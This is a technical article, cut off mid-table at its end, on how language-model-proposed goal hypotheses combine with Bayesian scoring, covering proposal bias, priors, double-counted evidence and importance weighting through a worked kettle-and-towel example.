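# Proposal bias when language models generate goal hypotheses for Bayesian scoring

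## How language models and Bayesian scoring are combined to infer goals

Goal inference means working out what a person is trying to achieve from what they say and do. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in a kitchen who says they want a quick Italian dinner and puts water on to boil. The robot beside them has to settle on a dish before it can fetch anything useful. It judges pasta more likely than rice, fetches the pasta, and then asks whether the sauce should be red or white.

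Several recent systems divide goal inference between two components. A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, reads a description of the scene and proposes candidate goals. A probabilistic model then scores each candidate by how well it accounts for the person's behaviour. Proposal bias is the distortion that arises when the language model proposes some goals far more often than is warranted and omits others. Whether the scoring corrects this bias depends on how the system combines the two components.

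### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a person boils a kettle and then carries a towel to the bedroom. Boiling water suggests tea, the most common reason to use a kettle. But making tea doesn't explain the towel well, and an observer who knows how people keep warm at night may think of a hot-water bottle. The observer has to weigh how common each goal is against how well it explains what the person did, and probability theory represents these two considerations with separate quantities.

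The prior, p(g), is the probability of goal g before anyone takes the behaviour into account. The likelihood, p(a|g), is the probability that the person would say or do a, the observed words or actions, if g were their goal. What the observer wants is the posterior, p(g|a), the probability of the goal after taking the behaviour into account. Bayes' rule supplies it:

p(g|a) = p(g) · p(a|g) / Σ p(g′) · p(a|g′)

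The denominator sums over every goal g′ that the person might have. It is the same for every goal being scored, so it doesn't change their ranking and only scales the posterior probabilities to add up to one. The posterior is therefore proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

Likelihoods, unlike priors, need not add up to one across goals. Each is the probability of the same behaviour given a different goal, and all of them may be tiny because any particular sequence of actions is improbable. Only the ratios between them matter when comparing goals. If carrying the towel is thirty times as probable under one goal as under another, the evidence favours the first by thirty to one.

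### Inverse planning

Priors can come from rough statistics about what people tend to do. Likelihoods are harder to get, since no one records how often people with a given goal take a given action. Inverse planning fills this gap by assuming that people act more or less sensibly, given what they want. Planning finds actions that would achieve a goal, and inverse planning reverses this by looking for the goal that would make the observed actions sensible.

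Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, use a widespread form of the assumption, the Boltzmann-rational policy. In terms of costs it reads:

p(a|s, g) = exp(−β · C(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(−β · C(s, a′, g))

Here, s is the current situation, C(s, a, g) is the lowest possible cost of reaching goal g when starting with action a, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ available to the person in s. Actions that lead to lower-cost routes get higher probabilities. The parameter β sets how strongly the person favors these actions. When β is zero, they act at random, and when it is large, they almost never take a detour. The likelihood of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

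In one of that study's scenarios, Alice, a game-show contestant, can walk to a gold trophy two steps to her east, a silver one three steps to her south, or a bronze one five steps to her south. She walks four steps south. Suppose she can move north, south, east or west, each move counts as one step, and β is 1. If she wants gold, her route takes two steps if she starts east and four if she starts in any other direction, so the formula gives a first step south a probability of about .10. If she wants silver or bronze, south is the only efficient start, with a probability of about .71. Her first step therefore already makes gold a poor explanation. Her fourth step is evidence against silver, because a player who wanted the silver trophy would have stopped at it. Human judges and the inverse planner both chose bronze. OpenAI's language models GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which answered the question directly,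 leaned towards silver.

The Boltzmann formula treats every mistake as a slip in a single action, but people also make mistakes because they have not thought far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models limits on planning instead. Its simulated agent searches for a plan until a randomly drawn budget runs out, carries out what it has, and plans again. The paper's inference algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, uses this model to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. In a pilot study, eight people watched ten trajectories through a maze, six of them inefficient or failed. The algorithm's probabilities correlated with the people's average judgements at .89, compared with .51 for a baseline with Boltzmann noise. Such a small pilot is weak evidence about human psychology, but it shows that the choice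 of likelihood model can matter a good deal when the person makes mistakes.

### Fixed lists of goals

Sequential Inverse Plan Search and NIPE also both rely on a list of goals written by the experimenters. The 2020 paper on Sequential Inverse Plan Search tested four domains with three, three, five and twenty goals, including three coloured gems in a maze and twenty combinations of attacks on computer servers. It gave every goal in a domain the same prior probability. NIPE scored three trophies with a prior that favoured those easier to reach, and having only three candidates let it compute the posterior exactly.

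Short lists of goals reduce computation. An inverse planner has to work out how an agent would pursue each goal, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of goals. Short lists also suited the experiments on how people weigh rival explanations, where it helps if people and models choose from the same options. As Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, using short lists leaves open how people come up with plausible goals in the first place.

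Outside the laboratory, a fixed list of goals becomes a problem because it can't cover everything a person might want. Ghose and colleagues note that the same ingredients make countless dishes, and the 2020 paper lists as a limitation that it considered only finite sets of goals, while the space of human goals "is easily infinite". A system with a fixed list also cannot recover from an omission, because Bayes' rule redistributes probability only among the goals on the list. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, build robot arms that share control with a person at a joystick, and their whole approach requires the person's true goal to be in the set the robot reasons over. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, raise the same objection to assistance games, a formal model of helping in which the goal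 space has to be complete before the conversation starts.

Listing more candidate goals has limited benefit. In an example from Fu and colleagues, someone holding a sponge could clean a plate with it or put it in the microwave. A list of every possible use of every object in a kitchen would consist mostly of absurd goals, and each takes as much computation to score as a sensible one. The goals worth listing also change from minute to minute. Once the oven door is open, for example, putting food in becomes a likely next step.

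People seem to infer goals without such a list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that an observer who sees someone boil a kettle can quickly guess that the goal is tea, because the two so often go together, and can then discard the guess if later actions don't fit it. Their model, built for a word puzzle, guessed goals using simple statistics about letter sequences. Language models are trained on text about a vast range of human activity and can make such guesses for almost any scene, which is why they are now used to generate the guesses.

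### From prompt to posterior

A propose-then-score system first describes its observations in words. Fu and colleagues' robot arm runs object-detection software on its camera images, fills in a template with the objects present and their locations, and adds the goals that the person has already completed or rejected. It then prompts the language model with this description and a request for likely goals.

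The language model proposes goals in ordinary language, which can be collected as a list or as separate samples. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, ask for a list and take four hypotheses from it. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, draws tens to hundreds of separate samples. Ellis's system has the same architecture, but it infers the hidden rule behind a few example numbers, such as "powers of two", instead of a goal. Separate samples can be used to estimate the proposal distribution, q(g|a), which is how often the language model suggests goal g when shown the behaviour a. A single list is less suited to this because its items depend on one another, since a model that has just written "make tea" will usually move on to something else.

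The proposals must depend on the behaviour for the method to work. When Ellis sampled rules without showing the language model the example numbers, the system's predictions matched human judgements poorly, because there are too many possible rules to find a good one by chance.

Repeated samples produce duplicates, so the system merges them. Ellis keeps one copy of each distinct rule and ignores how many times it was sampled. Merging goals written in free text takes some judgement. "Make tea" and "brew a cup of tea" are the same goal, but "have a hot drink" covers both tea and coffee, so keeping it as a separate entry counts the same possibility twice. The remaining distinct goals form the candidate set.

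The system then scores each candidate by multiplying its prior by its likelihood. Priors may be uniform or follow a simple rule, such as NIPE's, which gives nearby trophies a higher probability. Ellis got the closest match to people's answers by fitting the prior to human judgements.

Finally, the system divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to one. This sum replaces the denominator of Bayes' rule, but it covers only the candidate goals instead of every possible goal. Ellis states that the proposals must "account for much of the posterior mass" for this substitution to be sound. The renormalising step does not check that condition, and the results add up to one whether or not it holds.

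Most assistants repeat this process. Each new action changes the likelihoods, and from time to time the system asks the language model for new candidate goals. Fu and colleagues describe the older fixed-list systems as a special case of theirs in which the system requests goals only once, at the start.

### Three jobs for the language model

A language model in such a system can propose goals, but it can also supply the likelihood or translate a scene into a formal model that conventional software uses for scoring.

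When the language model judges the likelihood, the system doesn't need a planner or the formal description of the world that a planner requires. In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) use one model to suggest hypotheses and to score them. The model suggests a small set of hypotheses about what a person believes or wants, the system drops the unlikely ones, and the model estimates the conditional probabilities for Bayes' rule. Kim and colleagues have the model rate how probable the observed action is under each hypothesis on a six-step scale from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)", then convert the phrases to numbers. They found this steadier and more accurate than reading the probabilities from inside the model. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot has to infer which structure its human partner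 wants to build. The model first predicts what the partner would do under each candidate target, and a second request compares the predictions with what the partner did.

This approach has had uneven results. On a benchmark about a person searching a house for an object, the method of Kim and colleagues, used without further step-by-step reasoning, raised accuracy on questions about the person's beliefs for all four language models tested. It lowered accuracy on questions about the person's goals for all four, in the worst case from 42.9 to 27.6 per cent. There were only about a hundred goal questions, so the smaller drops may be noise. Because the same model suggests and rates the hypotheses, it is also unclear from the scores whether it suggested the wrong ones or rated the right ones badly.

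NIPE gives the language model a more modest role, as a translator. GPT-3.5 turns sentences such as "the bronze chest is behind a red door" into code, and a planner and Bayes' rule then infer the goal. Across eighteen scenarios, NIPE's probabilities correlated with human judgements at .927, compared with .658 for GPT-4 and .100 for GPT-3.5 when they answered directly. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so the gap is weak evidence of how well a current model would do unaided. But the GPT-3.5 results show that a model that could hardly do the inference itself could still translate well enough for NIPE to do it.

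In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) present LIRAS, a system in which a language model writes both the rules of the environment and a model of the agent in it, including the agent's possible goals, what it can see and the penalty for each action. All the goals start out equally probable, and an inverse planner computes the posterior from the agent's movements. To test whether the planner helped, they gave the language model the same formal description and had it answer the questions itself. Its answers matched people's much less closely than LIRAS's did. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) has a language model write many short Python programs instead of a separate list of goals. Each program is a complete guess at how the observed agent decides what to do.

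When the translated model includes the goal space, as it does in LIRAS, the language model is again proposing goals, but in code. A goal missing from the code can't be inferred, just like one missing from a list. The LIRAS experiments hardly tested the effect of missing goals because the task descriptions mostly named the options, such as the coloured gems in a maze or the food trucks on a campus.

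### The kettle example in numbers

Errors in proposing goals are easier to separate from errors in scoring them when the right answer is known. In this example, the person who boils a kettle and carries a towel to the bedroom can have only five goals: making tea, making coffee, cooking instant noodles, filling a hot-water bottle and descaling the kettle. A complete list like this isn't available in a real kitchen, but it makes it possible to compute an exact posterior here. All the numbers below are invented.

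| Goal | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | True posterior | Proposal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | .50 | .02 | .0100 | .200 | .70 |
| Coffee | .30 | .02 | .0060 | .120 | .25 |
| Noodles | .12 | .02 | .0024 | .048 | .04 |
| Hot-water bottle | .05 | .60 | .0300 | .601 | .009 |
| Descaling | .03 | .05 | .0015 | .030 | .001 |

Each likelihood is the probability of the whole sequence, kettle and towel, under that goal. People who want a drink or a meal seldom take a towel to the bedroom while the water boils, so the first three goals get .02. People filling a hot-water bottle often wrap it in a towel and put it in the bed, so that goal gets .60. The products of prior and likelihood add up to .0499, and dividing each product by that sum gives the true posterior, which is .0300 / .0499 = .601 for the hot-water bottle. Tea has ten times the prior probability of the bottle, but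 the behaviour is thirty times as probable under the bottle goal, so the bottle ends up three times as probable as tea.

The last column shows how often a hypothetical language model generates each goal when given both the kettle and the towel. It generates tea 70% of the time and the hot-water bottle about 0.9% of the time, although the bottle is by far the most probable goal.

That column shows two problems. First, the language model proposes goals at the wrong rates. It suggests tea three and a half times as often as the posterior warrants and the hot-water bottle about one sixty-seventh as often, so any system that treats these frequencies as probabilities inherits the error. Second, the model can leave out some goals entirely. An assistant that asks for ten suggestions will usually get none that mentions a hot-water bottle, and the .60 in the likelihood column then goes unused.

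## Why the proposal distribution is not the prior

In the kettle example, the language model suggests tea 70% of the time, but tea has a prior probability of .50. The 70% measures how often the model suggests tea, and the .50 measures how probable tea is before the evidence is considered, so the proposal frequency can't replace the prior even when the prior is hard to get. A system that confuses them can put the posterior of the hot-water bottle as low as .009 or as high as .976, when the true value is .601.

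The prior, p(g), is the share of people in a given situation who have goal g, whatever they then do. The proposal distribution, q(g|a), is defined for one language model, one prompt and one temperature (the setting that controls how much the model's answers vary). It is the share of answers that name g when the model is given the behaviour a and asked for a goal thousands of times. Rewording the prompt changes q but not p, because it does not change what people want.

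Which facts count as part of the situation is partly a matter of choice. More people want hot-water bottles on freezing nights, so a system could raise the prior for that goal in cold weather. It could also use the same prior in all weather and treat the cold as evidence in the likelihood. Either approach works as long as the system counts each fact only once.

Language models propose some goals less often than their prior probability warrants, and others more often. Suppose someone opens the fridge, looks inside for a few seconds and closes it again. Quite often they wanted nothing in particular, but people seldom write that down, so a model trained on what people write will tend to suggest that they wanted a snack or ingredients for dinner. Now suppose someone is digging in the garden after dark. Nearly everyone who does this has an ordinary reason, such as a blocked drain or a dead hamster.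 But bodies are often buried in gardens in crime fiction, so the model may propose hiding a murder victim far more often than people actually dig for that reason.

### What each weighting scheme estimates

Suppose a system draws many suggestions and gives each one a weight, w(g), that depends only on the goal it names. As the number of draws grows, the share of the total weight that goes to goal g approaches

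q(g|a) · w(g) / Σ q(g′|a) · w(g′)

The proposal rate enters this formula whether or not the designer intends it, because a goal proposed twice as often receives twice as many weights. The quantity the system estimates depends on the choice of w.

The simplest choice is to count suggestions, which means setting every weight to one. This gives q itself, so the hot-water bottle gets .009. For Bayes' rule to produce .009 as a posterior from the likelihoods in the kettle table, the bottle's prior would have to be about .0003, an oddly low three people in ten thousand instead of one in twenty.

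Multiplying the counts by the likelihood gives the bottle a score of .009 × .60 = .0054 and tea a score of .70 × .02 = .0140. The five scores add up to .02525, so the bottle's estimated probability is .0054 / .02525 = .214. This is Bayes' rule with q in place of the prior, and it would be exactly right if only 0.9% of people wanted a hot-water bottle to begin with. The towel raises the estimate for the bottle by a factor of 24, but it started so low that tea remains more probable, at .554.

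A designer who notices that the prior is missing may multiply by that too. Although the prior is correct, this makes the estimate worse, and the bottle's probability falls to .030. The mistake is easy to miss because all the terms of Bayes' rule are now present, but the suggestion counts remain as an extra factor. Tea is ten times as probable as the bottle under the prior and comes up 78 times as often among the suggestions. The towel favours the bottle by thirty to one, which isn't enough to outweigh both.

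To remove the extra factor, the system can score each distinct goal once, as Ellis does, or divide each weight by the goal's proposal rate. Either method gives .601 here if the system draws enough samples for all five goals to appear.

### Counting the evidence twice

In the kettle example, multiplying the counts by the likelihood helped, but not enough. With a better language model, it can make the result worse. The model sees the actions with the kettle and the towel before it suggests any goals, so its suggestions may already reflect what those actions imply.

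Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a model trained only to predict text can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt by inferring a hidden concept the examples share, and that this works like Bayesian inference. They supported this with theory and experiments on a small artificial data set. However, performance in those experiments varied with the order of the examples, and reordering independent examples should not change an exact posterior.

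Suppose a model did sample goals from the true posterior. Counting its suggestions would give the correct probability for the bottle, .601. Multiplying the counts by the likelihood would use the evidence a second time. The posterior odds of three to one for the bottle over tea already include the towel's likelihood ratio of thirty to one. Applying that ratio again raises the odds to ninety to one and the bottle's probability to .976. An assistant instructed to act once it is 95% sure would then act on evidence that justifies only 60% confidence.

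The table gives the bottle's probability under each scheme for three kinds of language model. The true value is .601 throughout.

| How the model proposes goals | Counts alone | Counts × likelihood | Counts × prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the rates in the kettle table | .009 | .214 | .030 |
| In proportion to the prior | .050 | .601 | .174 |
| In proportion to the true posterior | .601 | .976 | .862 |

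Multiplying counts by likelihood can give an answer that is far too low, exactly right or far too high, depending on the model that made the proposals. In an intermediate case, the model responds to the evidence at half strength, so its proposals follow the prior times the square root of the likelihood, and the answer is .888. We can't tell from a list of suggestions which of these models produced it, so we can't know the direction of the error in advance. A fixed correction for "too much tea" would help only if the model's bias always ran in that direction.

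### Large Language Bayes

Weighting each goal by its count times its likelihood is correct when the language model proposes goals in proportion to the prior. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) ensures this by defining the prior as the language model's own distribution over proposals. The language model reads a user's plain-language description of a statistical problem and writes many small statistical models in Stan, a language for specifying such models. Conventional software fits each one to the user's data and estimates its marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the data after averaging over its unknown quantities. The final answer is a weighted average of the statistical models' answers.

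The candidates here are statistical models instead of goals, but the structure is that of a propose-then-score system. The difference lies in the prompt. The language model sees the description, t, and does not see the data, x. Domke declares the resulting distribution over statistical models, p(m|t), to be the prior. The posterior is then proportional to p(m|t) · p(x|m). The correct weight for a draw is the posterior divided by the rate at which the draw comes up, and that rate is also p(m|t), so it cancels:

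p(m|t) · p(x|m) / p(m|t) = p(x|m)

The weights contain only the marginal likelihood, and nobody needs to know how probable the language model was to write any particular program.

In one of Domke's tests, a user has recorded whether it rained on each of 22 days and wants a forecast for the next. It rained on only eight days, but neighbouring days tended to be alike and the last three were wet. Of 1,024 generated models, 960 ran. A plain average of their forecasts gave a .573 chance of rain. Weighting the forecasts by marginal likelihood gave .793, because one model that captured runs of several days received most of the weight. The test shows that the weights matter, but there was no correct answer against which to check their accuracy. On two other problems, about opinion polls and city temperatures, Domke found that weighting had no obvious benefit over the plain average.

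This scheme uses frequency as the prior probability, so repeated draws have to stay in the sample. When Domke described a visibly bent coin, one statistical model had the most influence on the answer because the language model had written many others like it, although its marginal likelihood was not the highest. Merging duplicates is correct when a separate prior is available, but here it would have discarded the frequency information.

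In the kettle example, the prompt would describe the kitchen and the winter evening, leave out the kettle and the towel, and ask what the person might want. The method would sample many answers, keep duplicates, and weight each answer by the likelihood of the evidence given that goal. This works only if the prompt does not contain the evidence and the model's sampling distribution is an acceptable prior.

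### Keeping the evidence out of the prompt

Systems that infer goals usually show the language model the behaviour on purpose. The cancellation then fails because the model proposes goals from q(g|a), which cannot serve as a prior.

Evidence can also enter the proposal distribution through the training data. Domke wrote new problems and data sets for the experiments, reasoning that language models have probably been trained on the standard ones. A model trained on a famous data set could reproduce an analysis that others found to fit it, and weighting by fit would then count that fit twice.

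Feedback between rounds is a third route. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelSMC, an algorithm that keeps a population of candidate scientific simulators. It weights each simulator by the likelihood of the observed data, tends to discard poor ones and asks a language model to revise the rest. As in Large Language Bayes, the prior is the distribution of programs the language model generates, and the weights contain only the likelihood. But the prompt for each revision includes earlier candidates and an assessment of how they performed, so the proposals come to favour programs that fit the data, and weighting by likelihood then favours those programs again.

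Wahl and colleagues prove that the weighted population converges to the posterior if proposals match the prior, and they note that their practical algorithm departs from this assumption. Their experiments don't settle how much the departure matters. To check the weighting step, they removed the language model and drew uniformly from twenty candidates, so the proposals matched a flat prior by construction. The comparisons that did use a language model measured how well the best candidate fitted the data, not whether the candidates' probabilities were correct. A variant that kept only one candidate at a time, and so had no weights, scored better than the full algorithm on all three tasks.

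Hiding the evidence from the model can make it miss goals that the evidence favours. If a model sampled goals exactly in proportion to the prior in the kettle table, ten draws would still miss the hot-water bottle 60% of the time (.95 to the tenth power). It would miss far more often in a real kitchen, where people have hundreds of possible goals. More generally, Domke's analysis implies that the number of draws needed grows with the distance between prior and posterior, so the language model must not give vanishingly small probability to candidates that the data strongly favour. Domke used at least 1,024 draws per problem, which may take too long for an assistant that has to help before the kettle boils.

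A compromise is to split the evidence between the prompt and the likelihood. The prompt could mention the kettle but not the towel, and the system would treat the model's suggestions as a prior over the goals of someone who has boiled a kettle. The likelihood would then cover only the towel. This counts each fact once and still gives the model some evidence to base its suggestions on, but it depends on the model responding to the kettle in about the right way.

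### Whether the model's habits are an acceptable prior

Language models do adjust to what a description implies. Domke paired the same data, fourteen heads in twenty tosses, with three descriptions of the coin: fresh from the US mint, apparently standard but not closely examined, and visibly bent. The final estimates of the coin's bias differed in ways that seemed to fit the descriptions.

The sample also depends on factors unrelated to plausibility. Domke's system discards programs that fail to run, so its working prior is the distribution of programs that the language model can write correctly. On a problem about gold in a metal rod, only 192 of 16,384 programs ran. On the polling problem, 568 of 1,024 ran, and the more sophisticated attempts often failed, which tilts the prior towards simple models. A goal-inference system has a similar filter if it drops suggestions that its planner can't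 represent. It might keep "fill a hot-water bottle" but drop "comfort a sick child".

Another objection is that a hypothesis may collect extra probability merely because a model can express it in many ways. For example, "make tea", "brew tea" and "put the kettle on for a cuppa" can all describe the same goal. Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, gives the standard reply that the target posterior contains the same p(m|t) that generated the draws, so the sampler is still correct. Anyone who thinks such a hypothesis has too much probability is disputing the choice of prior.

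The reply is right about the sampler, and it may be enough for Domke's purposes, since there is no census of statistical models to show that a language model writes a certain kind too often. Goals are different because p(g) is meant to reflect how common a goal is among people in the situation. If 5% of them want a hot-water bottle but the language model proposes that goal only 0.9% of the time, the prior is still wrong after we declare it to be the model's distribution, even though the arithmetic is consistent.

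Xu's own criticism concerns the weights. Domke's software can't compute the marginal likelihood exactly, so it uses a lower bound that depends on how a program is written. Xu took two programs that express the same hierarchical model (one in which group-level quantities govern individual ones) and found that their weights differed by a factor of 6.1 under a common approximation and 1.9 under a close imitation of Domke's. Xu then asked six language models for 360 programs. GPT-4o mini used one of these forms, called "centered", in all 47 programs that could be classified, while Claude Opus 5 used it in none of 57 and GPT-5.5 used it about half the time. Both forms express the same hypothesis, so the finding doesn't show that the models hold different priors over hypotheses, but it does show how much of what a language model writes is fixed habit. A system that asks a language model to judge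 likelihoods could have the same problem if it scores "make tea" and "brew a cup of tea" differently.

*Stacking* avoids the dispute over wording. It chooses weights so that the combined candidates predict as well as possible, so a second copy of the same candidate adds nothing. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) proposes it as an alternative to Domke's weights when none of the generated models is true. Stacking has serious drawbacks for goals. The weights would measure how useful a candidate is for prediction, not how probable it is that the person has that goal, and a single trip from the kettle to the bedroom provides little data for testing predictions.

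### Getting a prior from a language model

A system that shows the model the behaviour must get its prior from somewhere else. One option is to query a language model again without showing it the behaviour. A base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, assigns a probability to any piece of text, so the system can describe the kitchen and compute how probable "She wants to make tea" is as a continuation.

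This gives a number for every goal, including goals that the proposer rarely mentions, but the number is the probability of one particular wording. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its successive parts, so a long sentence such as "She wants to fill a hot-water bottle" tends to score lower than a short one. To get the probability of the goal, the system would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways of expressing it. Even that sum would measure how often people write about the goal in such scenes, which is the same problem as with the digging neighbour.

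The system could also ask the model for the probability of each goal. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), drawing on several earlier studies, reports that models asked for a single probability tend to answer near the extremes and rarely in the middle. Asking for several candidates at once, each with a probability, reduces the error for some models and data sets. If the system asks about each goal separately, the probabilities for five competing goals may also not add up to one.

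Such priors can be useful in small-sample regression, which predicts a quantity from several measured features using very little data. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) tested priors that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite supplied for the strength and direction of each feature's effect. With twenty data points, on data too recent or obscure for the model to have memorised, the elicited prior gave a typical prediction error of 1.011, compared with 1.074 for a prior tuned to the data and 1.125 for a deliberately vague one. On three problems with invented formulas, the model's guesses correlated at .93 to .99 with the true coefficients. The prior beat a tuned baseline on two of the three with twenty data points but had lost its advantage by fifty. Goal inference usually has only a handful of actions to go on, which puts it at the small end of that range.

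The same experiments showed how such a prior goes wrong. Shuffling the descriptions of the features barely changed the priors on 17 of 28 problems. But on a data set whose features were labeled only X1 to X8, the prior reflected the false descriptions, and in the worst case predictions were 53% worse than with the vague prior. Treating several answers from the model as independent also made the prior overconfident. Similarly, if one model suggests tea as the goal a hundred times, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred.

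A model may not use the prior it states. *AutoElicit* (2024) addresses this by having the model make predictions, fitting a simple formula to them, and deriving the prior that the formula implies, which can be compared with the stated prior. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) uses a procedure that would carry over more easily to goals. The researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o for the chance that a man or a woman in a story was the doctor, and for likelihoods and posteriors, varying the order. They then computed the posterior implied by each session's own prior and likelihoods. In the kettle example, a large gap between the computed and stated posteriors would mean that at least one of the three answers was not what the model used.

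### Iterated in-context learning

A more indirect method tries to recover the prior without asking for it. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted this method from experiments on people. To find GPT-4's prior for how long men live, they gave it a man's current age and asked for his age at death. If the answer was 80, the program picked a new current age at random between 1 and 80 and asked again in a fresh prompt. They ran 100 such chains for 12 rounds each.

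In each round of the method, the model produces a hypothesis h from data d, and the program then produces new data from h. If the model samples its answers from its posterior, p(h|d), and the program samples data from the likelihood the model assumes, p(d|h), this alternation is a Gibbs sampler, a standard algorithm for sampling from a joint distribution by drawing one part at a time. After enough rounds, the starting value no longer matters and the hypotheses follow the prior, p(h).

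For lifespans, film lengths and other everyday quantities, GPT-4's recovered priors peaked at about the same values as people's, although Zhu and Griffiths had to compare them by eye because the human data were available only as graphs. They also checked whether a recovered prior could predict GPT-4's other judgements about causes and effects. For causes that produce an effect, it did slightly better than a uniform prior, with a correlation of .86 against .85. For causes that prevent an effect, it had a higher correlation than the uniform prior, .79 against .72, but a marginally larger typical error.

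In the coin experiments, the recovered prior had most of its mass near 0 and 1, as if most coins always landed the same way up. Experiments on people had found a similar pattern, but Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that it can arise without any prior. Suppose a model repeats the proportion it sees. Shown seven heads in ten tosses, it predicts 70 in 100. The program then simulates ten tosses of a coin with that bias and might get eight heads, so the next prediction is 80. The number of heads drifts until it reaches zero or ten, where it stays. Chains that start at seven heads end at ten heads 70% of the time and at zero 30% of the time. An observer who treats these endpoints as samples from a prior will wrongly conclude that the model strongly believes coins are biased.

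Cui and Yu's test starts the chains at different values. A true Gibbs sampler ends with the same distribution each time, whereas a chain that copies proportions ends with one that depends on its starting value. On the coin task, GPT-4o mini failed the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B passed, and their recovered priors were not concentrated at the two extremes. GPT-4o always ended near all heads because it avoided predicting zero, and the small Gemma 2 2B showed the reverse pattern. On the lifespan task, all six passed. A model can therefore behave like a sampler on one task and not on another. These models date from 2024, so a current model would need its own check on the task at hand.

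The same chain could run on goals. The system would show the model a behaviour, take one suggested goal, have a planner simulate someone pursuing it, and show the model the new behaviour. But if the model answers "tea" whenever it sees a kettle, the chain would settle on tea, which would look like a prior of 1. A second chain that starts with someone pouring vinegar into the kettle might settle on descaling, and the disagreement between the chains would expose the problem. Even if the model samples properly, the result could be misleading, because the planner and the model may assign different probabilities to the ways people fill hot-water bottles. *PriorProbe* (2026), a study of people's priors about facial expressions, makes this criticism of iterated learning in general, arguing that the experimenter's likelihood drives the chain and the recovered prior can be biased if that likelihood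 doesn't match the participant's.

### Priors from outside the model

The most direct way to estimate the prior is to record how often people in the situation have each goal. If one use of the kettle in twenty is for a hot-water bottle, the prior is .05. Sensors record actions, not goals, so someone has to ask people what they were trying to do. Inferring the goals from the actions would require the prior that the records were supposed to provide. The prior also varies by household. One with a cold bedroom may use hot-water bottles every night, and national statistics would badly understate this. A goal that never appears in the records needs a small nonzero prior, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a prior of zero. Some tasks have a convenient substitute for these records, such as a dampened version of word frequency in print when the goals are words in a puzzle.

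Where records are missing, people can rate how common various goals are, or a designer can tune the prior until the system's answers match people's, as Ellis did. But people's stated probabilities are often incoherent, as *PriorProbe* notes, and they can be wrong in consistent ways. Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4 estimated how long pharaohs reigned better than people did, because people tend to apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt. A prior tuned to human answers will reproduce such errors. That suits a researcher modelling human inference, but records may be better for an assistant that needs accurate estimates of what people do in kitchens.

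Many systems use a flat prior, which gives every candidate the same probability. This assumption is stable when experimenters fix the list of goals in advance, but when a language model writes the list, each goal's prior depends on what else the model includes. The table shows the effect on the hot-water bottle, with the likelihoods unchanged.

| Candidate set | Flat prior for the bottle | Posterior for the bottle |
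|---|---|---|
| All five goals | .200 | .845 |
| Tea, coffee, bottle | .333 | .938 |
| Tea, bottle | .500 | .968 |
| All five, with tea split into fifteen varieties | .053 | .606 |

The person is the same in every row. Dropping noodles and descaling raises the bottle's probability by .093, though neither was a likely goal. The last row comes close to the true posterior of .601 only because one nineteenth happens to be near the bottle's real prior of one twentieth. A model that listed fifteen kinds of tea would have corrected the error by accident, while one that listed fifteen ways of using a hot-water bottle would have made it worse.

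So proposal rates can still affect the prior through the candidate set, even after a system stops counting repeats. A system can limit this by assigning the prior to each goal instead of each list entry. Tea then keeps its prior of .50 however many varieties appear, and the varieties share it. This requires a prior for tea that doesn't come from the list.

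## How importance weighting corrects for over- and under-proposed goals

Dividing each weight by the goal's proposal rate is a case of importance sampling, a general method for estimating one distribution from draws made from another. It was first used around 1950, in nuclear shielding calculations (Hesterberg, 1995, *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*). If an outcome is drawn twice as often as it should be, each draw of it counts half as much. In goal inference, the draws come from the proposal distribution, q(g|a), and are used to estimate the posterior, p(g|a).

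### Weighting each draw

A system that uses importance sampling asks the language model for a goal n times, in separate requests, and keeps the duplicates. It then gives each draw an importance weight:

w(g) = p(g) · p(a|g) / q(g|a)

The estimated posterior probability of a goal is its share of the total weight. The proposal rate cancels because a goal that the model suggests often brings in many small weights, while a goal that it seldom suggests brings in a few large ones. The average weight that one draw adds to goal g, and then to all the goals together, is:

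q(g|a) · p(g) · p(a|g) / q(g|a) = p(g) · p(a|g)

Σ p(g) · p(a|g) = p(a)

The first line is prior times likelihood, and the second is the denominator of Bayes' rule, so dividing the first by the second gives the posterior. The table applies this to the person with the kettle and the towel.

| Goal | Prior × likelihood | Proposal rate | Weight per draw | Average draws in 100 | Average total weight in 100 draws |
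|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | .0100 | .70 | .014 | 70 | 1.00 |
| Coffee | .0060 | .25 | .024 | 25 | 0.60 |
| Noodles | .0024 | .04 | .060 | 4 | 0.24 |
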